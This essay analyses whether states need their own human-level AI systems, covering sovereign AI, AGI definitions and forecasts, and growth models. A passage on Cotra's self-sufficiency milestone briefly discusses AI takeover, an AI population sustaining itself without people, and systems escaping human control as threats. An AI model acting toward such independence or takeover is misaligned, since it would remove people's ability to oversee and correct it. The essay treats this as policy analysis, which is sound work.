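# Human-Level AI and National Control: Would States Need Their Own Systems?

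## The argument for national AI systems, and its terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's introduction to a research programme at the American think tank RAND, defines it more loosely as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

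Some analysts think that once human-level AI exists, every state will need its own system, or at least authority over a company that has one. On this view, a state with neither would lose wealth, security and independence. The United States and China, where the leading companies are based, would have to decide how far to own or direct those companies. Middle powers such as Germany, Japan and Canada, which have real resources but no frontier AI company, would have to choose between building their own system, working with allies and renting access to someone else's.

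The argument rests on five premises.

1. At about human level, AI becomes decisive for a state's wealth and security.
2. The strongest systems will stay with a few countries and companies.
3. Outsiders cannot count on permission to use them.
4. Ownership or control would cure this.
5. Ownership or control is worth its cost and its dangers.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If AI ability spreads quickly, a state can buy from someone else, and if suppliers are dependable, it can rent. Each later section tests one premise.

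People who accept the argument's early premises often do not accept its conclusion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that states which fail to adopt AI will lose influence at home and abroad, and expects frontier development to stay concentrated because it takes so much capital, talent and energy. But it advises leaders against trying to do everything at home. Mitre and Predd make a weaker claim, calling AI that substitutes for human ability only a technically credible possibility. They want Washington to plan for it because being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing for something that never happens.

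The best single piece of evidence for the premise about permission dates from June 12, 2026. The US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. A company can also restrict its own government's use of its models. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for certain purposes.

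### Where the argument came from

The technology investor Ian Hogarth made much of this argument in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics and make AI the most important area of government policy. He gave three reasons: AI would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, it would change warfare, and it would eventually speed up science itself. He suspected the last would be the most destabilising. In the extreme case, the country that invested best in each of these areas would end up ahead of the others.

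Hogarth predicted that countries without a leading AI company would become dependent on others. The essay quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected that most countries would be unable to tax foreign AI companies and so would end up living on subsidies from China or the United States. Hogarth called that "a new kind of colonialism". His British example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, or should even now reverse it.

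Hogarth also listed nine things a state can do, roughly from the most common to the rarest: fund research, set standards, subsidize venture capital, invest directly in companies, buy their products, block foreign takeovers, block foreign investment, block foreign partnerships, and nationalize companies. Hogarth expected states to use the rarer measures much more within a few years.

Hogarth's forecasts have a mixed record. Governments do now bargain over AI companies' shares and exports, though none has nationalized a leading developer. He thought Washington would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action to keep them strong against China, but it later sued both. He also estimated that the biggest companies' computing bills were hundreds of millions of dollars, a small sum compared with a state budget, and inferred that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete with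 them directly. That inference has held up least well. The London policy institute Chatham House now judges that no middle power can feasibly match American and Chinese scale and spending.

Hogarth predicted this race but did not welcome it. He hoped AI would eventually become a global public good, with some protective "AI patriotism" in smaller countries along the way. Later writers have narrowed the term "AI nationalism". *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) uses it only for policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, intentionally or not, and excludes policies that merely build up domestic AI.

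### What a frontier system is made of

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. To make one, a developer feeds a huge body of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts the material well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is a file of these numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to somebody else's computers.

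The main inputs are compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), data, skilled staff and capital. Each has its own bottleneck. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that American firms design most advanced chips, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people could contribute to the leading edge of research. Chatham House finds that middle powers are severely constrained on nearly every input, and adds that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient. The premise about ownership can therefore mean, at most, having enough control over the parts that matter.

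As of December 2026, private companies, most of them American, build the frontier AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Chinese developers are some months behind, and several of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Ownership, control and access

Owning an AI system means holding the asset, controlling it means deciding who gets it and how they use it, and having access means being permitted to use it. With everyday property, one person usually has all three, but in AI they can be split between parties even within one company. Under the restructuring that Fortune (2025) described, Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and keeps access to its technology through 2032. A nonprofit foundation has legal control, though its stake is slightly smaller, at 26% according to The Next Web (2026).

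Three practical questions distinguish these relations more clearly than their names do: who can switch the system off, who can change it, and who decides how it is used. Here are the answers for four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off | Who can change it | Who decides its uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model in a data centre on German soil | The German operator; usually also the American suppliers, and Washington through them | The American developer | German users, within the developer's terms and US law |
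| Downloaded Chinese open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, within the licence |
| Company in which a government holds 5% of the shares, with no veto | The company | The company | The company, within the law |
| Private Chinese company under party guidance | The company, or the authorities by order | The company, to official requirements | The company, within limits the party sets |

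In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) and the German software firm SAP announced the German arrangement, a service for public employees due to start in 2026. OpenAI supplies the model, Microsoft provides the cloud technology, and SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud runs the service locally. To support it, SAP planned to expand to 4,000 AI chips in Germany. The partners call the service sovereign, and it may well be with respect to data, but protecting data does not ensure that the service stays available. Microsoft, for instance, lets some customers hold their own encryption keys, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft but does not keep a model running.

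SAP and Microsoft have worked on the second problem. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) announced an agreement to keep business going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe, and Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reported that SAP would maintain those services for Delos's government clients. The agreement covers Microsoft's cloud, but these clients could still lose an OpenAI model running on it if OpenAI had to withdraw the model.

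Microsoft (2026) offers large models that run on local machines fully disconnected from its own network, so in principle nobody abroad can turn them off remotely. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how separate such systems really are. Even a completely isolated model becomes outdated, and Singh and Sengupta point out that each update can reintroduce foreign dependence. OpenAI's offerings also let customers adapt a model locally but not inspect or modify the underlying system.

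In *When Governments Pull the Plug*, the lawyer Theodore Christakis (2025) found that orders suspending core digital services had been rare and narrow, and that governments other than the United States could also trigger them. In 2025, for example, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil company Nayara Energy for some days after the European Union sanctioned it. Christakis was writing nine months before the Anthropic order, which was broader than the orders he described.

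A ministry that downloads a Chinese open-weight model is better placed on all three counts, though it has paid nothing and owns no part of the developer. It can run the copy, inspect it and train it further without anyone's permission. This complicates the argument, because if a national AI system is one that a state owns or can direct, and that no foreign party can switch off, then a downloaded copy already qualifies. Any government with a decent data centre could have one. It could not get a national *frontier* system this way, because the developer decides whether to publish the next model, and the weights arrive without the training data or the know-how that produced them. The ministry also still needs a supplier of chips. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether being some months behind matters, which in turn depends on the first two premises.

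A 5% stake would give a government very little control over an AI company. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a stake of that size, though The Next Web notes that its voting rights would still have to be settled. S. Yash Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any such stake should be deliberately passive, with capped or suspended votes and no special power over what models produce, so that the state does not become editor and protector of a company it should be regulating. A stake like that would pay dividends, but it would not have let the government stop Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Commerce Department did so without a stake, using national-security export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government would have far more control if it held half of all voting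 shares, which Senator Bernie Sanders's bill demands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

The Chinese company is the reverse case, because founders and investors own it but the authorities can still steer it. Hogarth mentioned talk in 2018 of the state taking "special management shares" of 1% in technology companies, and a 1% share with special rights can carry more control than a 5% share without them. How tightly the party steers in practice varies, and a foreign customer has little way of knowing. Whether the supplier is private or state-owned may matter little to a foreign government that rents the company's service. If the government has downloaded the weights instead, guidance from Beijing affects the company's next model but not the copy the government already has.

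### What "sovereign AI" covers

Governments mostly discuss this as "sovereign AI", the policy of building or securing AI under national authority. Chatham House defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The definition is broad enough to cover both a rule about where hospitals store their records and a plan to train a rival to the best American models.

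Part of the trouble is that sovereignty was never one idea. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, match four older senses of the word to AI policies:

- Control over what crosses the border leads to rules that keep data at home.
- Effective authority inside the country leads to control of data and infrastructure. Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed this kind of authority over their own data since 1998, against the federal government.
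- The exclusion of outside powers leads to national language models. South Korean efforts gained force after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea.
- Recognition by other states leads to alliances and shared projects.

Sovereignty can be defined in several ways even for a single layer of the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) observes that "compute sovereignty" can refer to the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. Delos Cloud meets the first two criteria but would probably fail the third, as would nearly everyone else. Weaker forms of sovereignty can also provide less control than the label suggests. Singh and Sengupta note that a law requiring local storage does not stop foreign firms from accessing and managing the data.

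Singh and Sengupta also try to put the idea into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), compute (*C*), control over models (*M*) and fit with local languages and values (*N*), with diminishing returns to spending on each, and add the scores up:

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*

The weights *w* sum to 1 and express the government's own priorities. A government that gives models a weight of 0.1 can therefore score close to 0.9 without spending anything on models. This is reasonable for a planning tool, since countries want different things. But two governments with identical assets can report very different sovereignty scores, and readers can't tell from a high score whether a government has a frontier system.

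The US government alone has worked with three meanings of sovereignty, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI by adopting American technology and running it under their own control. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called digital sovereignty a trap in which countries spend heavily to copy last year's breakthroughs. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, issued between the two speeches, showed in practice that foreign access to frontier AI depended on Washington.

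Sellers have good reason to keep the word "sovereign" vague. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2023 that every country needs to build its own sovereign AI. Meinhardt and colleagues put Nvidia's sovereign AI business at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, and count 25 countries with Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI. OpenAI uses the same term for localized access to models it continues to own. Most of the smaller "sovereign" suppliers in the survey also build on foreign chips, clouds or models. The survey concludes that these products tend to shift dependence rather than remove it. Its publisher, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes money from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, so a conclusion that doesn't favour such companies is, if anything, more credible.

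Haakon Huynh, in *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, complains that "AI sovereignty", left undefined, can "justify almost anything". The remedy is to ask what a government fears. The Atlantic Council argues that each stated goal of sovereign AI calls for a different level of domestic capability and control. A country worried about its language can adapt an open-weight model. If the worry is foreign access to tax records, a locally run cloud may be enough. Only a government that fears losing access to the best systems, at a time when wealth and security depend on them, has a reason to want a frontier system of its own.

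## Whether human-level AI is a threshold at all

The first premise holds that AI becomes decisive for a state's wealth and security at about human level. A government can plan around that threshold only if it can tell when AI has reached it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sort the many definitions of human-level AI into three groups: those that define it by its effect on the world, by its inner workings, and by its behaviour in tests.

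### How people define it

The best-known definition of AGI by its effects is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some people use economic figures instead. METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output in *AGI*, its short survey of definitions.

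Definitions like these measure what a finance ministry cares about, but nobody can apply them in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on the world as well as the AI system. For example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this, so AI would not outperform people at this job however capable it was.

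Other researchers care about whether a machine reasons, learns and understands causes as people do. According to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* (2025), the book that popularized the term AGI required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Nobody can observe such qualities directly, so researchers look for behaviour that would reveal them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers always turn out to be able to build systems that pass these tests, including the Turing test, without having the qualities. These qualities hardly matter to a state, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the system behind it understands what it is doing.

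Most definitions now rely on tested behaviour. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, *Levels of AGI*, that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "competent" general system as one that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo reached the "virtuoso" level, but only at Go. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of the time at the lowest level, "emerging". According to Sun, they thought most people who talk about AGI mean the "competent" level.

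*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a pass mark instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It borrows its tests from psychology, where the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. The paper derives ten abilities from this theory and gives each up to ten points, and a total of 100% is AGI. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

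| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

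GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as what was said in yesterday's conversation. The total score depends on weighting the abilities equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a lack of long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a test that psychologists validated on people measures the same thing in a machine.

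*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting its percentile on each of ten mental faculties. It sets no pass mark. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing tests are good enough for this comparison. The gaps in testing are large for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

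Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic change, and this is a serious problem for the first premise. Researchers can test a model's memory or reasoning in a laboratory, but they can infer little from the result about national wealth or security. Definitions based on AI's effects do concern wealth, but a government could apply them only after those effects had occurred.

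### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how widely the definitions differ. It easily meets the European Union's definition of a "general-purpose AI model", which requires only that a model competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this standard is much lower than any for AGI.

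Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. The test puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that preserved the state of its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, but they concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

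Astra probably falls short of OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "proto-AGI". He saw a major advance in computer use, rapid learning and persistent reasoning, but no public evidence that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work.

### The case against a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to treat human-level AI as a threshold. They reject the common comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing that human-level AI lacks the two properties that made the bomb a milestone. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate effects, because it helped to end the war and then reordered world politics.

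Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no observable point at which AI crosses the threshold, and they cite the reception of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that each observer was thinking of a different line of work, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product varies enormously among them. They also expect no immediate effects, because they think firms and public bodies take decades to absorb a new technology.

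They then separate capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, from power, which is what it can change in the world. Power depends on the permissions, tools and money that people give the system. They say that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. On this view, no level of capability puts AI out of human control by itself, because people can decline to hand over the power.

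Nobody can therefore recognize when a model crosses the threshold. People care about AGI because of its expected consequences, but those depend on decisions that firms, regulators and governments make after a developer releases a model, so anyone could identify the transformative model only in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to national projects, arguing that those running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no way of knowing when they had reached their goal or how much more money they needed.

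The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it is less reassuring when states compete. A government that fears a rival may give its systems more authority than it would otherwise think wise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong business reasons to keep AI under oversight, and that regulation can add more. But armies have different incentives, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI. Its argument therefore applies much more to the economic half of the first premise than to the security half.

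They also concede that AI that improves AI might speed up progress without limit, which could produce sudden effects. They doubt this will happen, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all slow the process, but they still want early-warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not help, since AI could reach human level without improving itself in this way, or improve itself in this way without reaching human level.

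### What 2026 showed

AI's rapid improvement in 2026 severely tested the essay. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every environment in it, while frontier models scored below 1%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7%. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

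VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in ten days that November, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, along with proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. Amodei's example of a capability was proving unsolved theorems, which AI systems can now do.

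Yet there was no agreed moment when AI crossed the threshold. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and OpenAI made no official declaration. Brockman also suggested that people might one day look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, which is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hindsight.

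People had made such claims before. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that serious people said AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away. Sun had predicted much of this, expecting a company to declare AGI, people to argue online about whether it counted, and the world outside to look much the same as the day before.

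So the essay was right that nobody would be able to observe a crossing. The further claim in its subtitle, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, looks weaker. Mathematics changed abruptly, and so did foreign customers' access to Anthropic's best models after the June order. Because the order was a political decision rather than an action by the models, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people still held power. But a foreign ministry that lost its access would have felt a sudden impact anyway.

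The proofs are also poor evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work. VentureBeat noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Negele and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI able to win a Nobel Prize might be easier to build than AI that reliably does mundane office work, because science can be an easier environment to train in. If so, a country with access to an AI that is the best mathematician in the world could still need people to run its tax office.

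### Narrower thresholds

Someone who accepts all this can still believe in thresholds more specific than "human level". Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems were far from all of these ideas, the differences between them did not matter, and the term usefully distinguished general systems from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. But today's systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Of three people discussing AGI, one may now mean o3 with tools, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and the third a copy of the human mind, including consciousness.

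Her remedy is to name the milestone that would change things, and explain why it would. She suggests four:

- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an explosive rise in AI ability.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips and could dispense with them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

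Automated AI research matters most for national control, because a state that had it first might use it to extend its lead. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Negele and colleagues cite one theoretical estimate of a 40% chance that such automation would compress three years of progress into four months. But specialists disagree about whether this acceleration would transform the economy. Because of that disagreement, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests), though these groups were far too small to settle the question.

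Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has worked out self-sufficiency in more detail. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, which would mean repairing power stations, mining quartz, making chips and building the robots for all of it. The test depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what AI can do, so it combines capability and power. Cotra thinks that is an advantage because she expects the AI industry to automate itself as soon as it can. She still foresees an ambiguous period when people continue to do odd jobs and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

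Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. A takeover would threaten every state at once, and a national system would not obviously protect its owner, since that system might be part of the threat. Her threshold is therefore a weak reason for each country to build its own AI, though it is a reason to take the problem of controlling AI seriously.

Specific dangerous abilities are a more practical kind of threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, name three: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They want policy to depend on these abilities rather than on AGI, which they think has no clear finish line. Their example is an AI that threatens national security but does not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. Hendrycks later helped write *A Definition of AGI*,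 which sets a finish line at a score of 100%. That paper is still consistent with the earlier advice, because it lists AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can attack power grids as developments that may come before or after AGI.

### Forecasts, with their definitions

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used one of the strictest definitions. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date. The system must also be on sale, so a secret government system would not count.

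The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in that case expected it by 2050. If that date is read as a 50% chance by 2050, simply multiplying the two figures gives an overall chance of AGI by then of about 40%, which passes 50% only in the later 2050s.

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, and possibly earlier. They define AGI as matching or exceeding people at most economically useful cognitive work, a much lower bar than every occupation. They also make a weaker claim by giving a plausible window rather than a median date. The two forecasts are less opposed than they look, because the institute's experts put about a 20% chance on AGI by their much stricter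 definition arriving by 2039.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success | Even chance by 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters in late 2024, cited by Negele and colleagues | A general AI that can also do robotics | Even chance by 2031 |
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence | A self-sufficient AI population | More likely than not by early 2036 |
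| Negele and colleagues | AI that matches people at most useful cognitive work | Plausible from 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Mathematical models that Epoch AI reviewed in 2023, cited by Negele and colleagues | AI with effects like the industrial revolution's | Median of 2080 to 2090 |

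Within one panel, the same experts expect AI to do day-long software tasks by 2030 and to fully surpass professionals in 2050, so changing the definition alone moves the date by twenty years. The superforecasters' dates are 2028 and 2047. Definitions don't explain all the differences between groups, however. Cotra expects a milestone that includes mines and chip factories well before the institute's experts expect one that involves only office work, so forecasters also disagree about AI itself.

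Forecasts also depend on the forecasters' methods. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, shifted its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because it had improved its model and less because of new evidence. It found nothing close to a consensus among experts. Governments should probably treat any single predicted year with suspicion, and first ask which milestone it refers to.

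### Acting on dangers instead of generality

Governments and companies have mostly acted on specific dangers without first deciding whether a system counts as AGI. Washington did not need to decide whether Anthropic's models were human-level before issuing the June order. Developers test their models for particular abilities. METR's survey cites a 2024 OpenAI report in which evaluators preferred a model's plans for creating biological threats to experts' plans 72% of the time. European law does start from generality, but its threshold is so low that almost any modern chatbot would meet it.

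The few commitments tied to AGI itself have been awkward to apply. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It would be hard to hold the company to this, because which project is close depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also attached consequences to AGI, which the two companies reportedly defined as $100 billion in profits. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

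This supports the first premise in one respect. If specific abilities are what matter, AI could become decisive for a state's security well before it matches people at most intellectual work, and a government that waited for an agreed announcement of AGI might never get one.

But it weakens the premise as the argument uses it. Different dangers need different remedies. A country that fears AI cyberattacks needs to find and fix vulnerabilities in its networks, and one that fears engineered viruses needs controls on DNA synthesis and good disease surveillance. Some of that work may require access to a frontier system, but none of it clearly requires owning one. Economic strength has no obvious threshold either, since AI may take over some occupations years before others. The premise should therefore be restated to specify which ability would be decisive, for what, and how long a lead in it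 would last. Automated AI research is the strongest candidate because it might make a small lead grow, whereas most of the other abilities on these lists would lose much of their strategic value once rivals caught up.

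## What human-level AI would do to a country's economic position

A country's output depends heavily on how many skilled people it has, and each takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. A company whose AI system can do an engineer's work can run a second copy as soon as it has the chips and electricity. If such copies could replace skilled workers in most jobs, a country's output would depend much less on its population and much more on its compute and energy. Europe would start from a weak position. Negele and colleagues put its share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%, and its electricity is significantly more expensive than America's.

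AI would also change who gets paid for intellectual work. Suppose a German engineering firm spends €10 million a year on design staff, and AI could do half their work. If several foreign suppliers compete and the price falls to €1 million, the firm saves €4 million, most of which may stay in Germany as profit or lower prices. A supplier without competitors could charge almost €5 million, and nearly all the gain would go abroad. Either way, the staff lose €5 million in salaries unless they find other work, and the government loses the tax on that money. An importing country's gains therefore depend on how many suppliers it can choose between and how good their AI is.

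Economists disagree about how much extra output to expect. According to the survey in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones found that the effect on growth depends on how easily AI can substitute for people, where the bottlenecks are, and how research produces new ideas. Korinek and Suh describe transitions to AGI in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. The survey concludes that forecasts of output after AGI are "radically assumption-sensitive".

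### How much a head start is worth

Take a country with 26% of world output, which is close to the American share. Suppose AI raises its growth to 20% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. Its share after *t* years is:

share = 26 × 1.20<sup>*t*</sup> / (26 × 1.20<sup>*t*</sup> + 74 × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup>)

If the first country to develop human-level AI keeps growing faster than the rest of the world, it passes half of world output in just under seven years. If the rest of the world matches its growth rate after one year, the country's share settles at about 29%, three percentage points above where it started. If that takes five years, the share settles at about 43%. The length of the lead therefore matters far more than which country is first.

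The result also depends on the growth rate, as the same calculation shows for slower leaders.

| Leader's yearly growth | Share after a 1-year lead | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 43% | 62% | 7 years |
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 40% | 16 years |
| 6% | 27% | 29% | 32% | 36 years |

Even 6% would be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% a year, as *AGI is not a milestone* points out, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Leads in AI models, by contrast, have so far lasted months.

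Output in the other countries in this example still rises by 16% over five years. A middle power that starts with 4% of world output would slip to about 3.1%, which would reduce its international influence but not its budget. People who say that a country without its own AI would lose wealth often mean this relative loss. It matters most if the leader can turn its larger share into power over others.

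### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In the example, the shares stop changing once everyone grows at the same rate. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a case in which they would keep diverging. It asks whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

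Its starting assumption is stronger than human-level AI as most people define it, because machines also have to do physical work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. Growth would speed up over time instead of continuing at a steady rate. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

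Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The equation implies a growth rate of *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio would hold if both grew at the same steady rate. Under this equation, the American economy would start out growing about eight times as fast as Britain's. The equation also gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can describe a real economy only until growth runs into physical limits.

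A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version makes the same point without the equation. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still about 14 years ahead, but that is now enough time for seven doublings, so its output is about 128 times the other country's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

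Davidson considers the objection that countries trade, which makes the trading bloc the relevant unit. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other 75% traded with one another, the others would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. America alone might get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 72% of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's share could only have risen eightfold if it started small.

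No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making chip-production machines. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the United States would still have its majority share of world output, and a short setback might seem worthwhile for lasting dominance. It could also decouple gradually.

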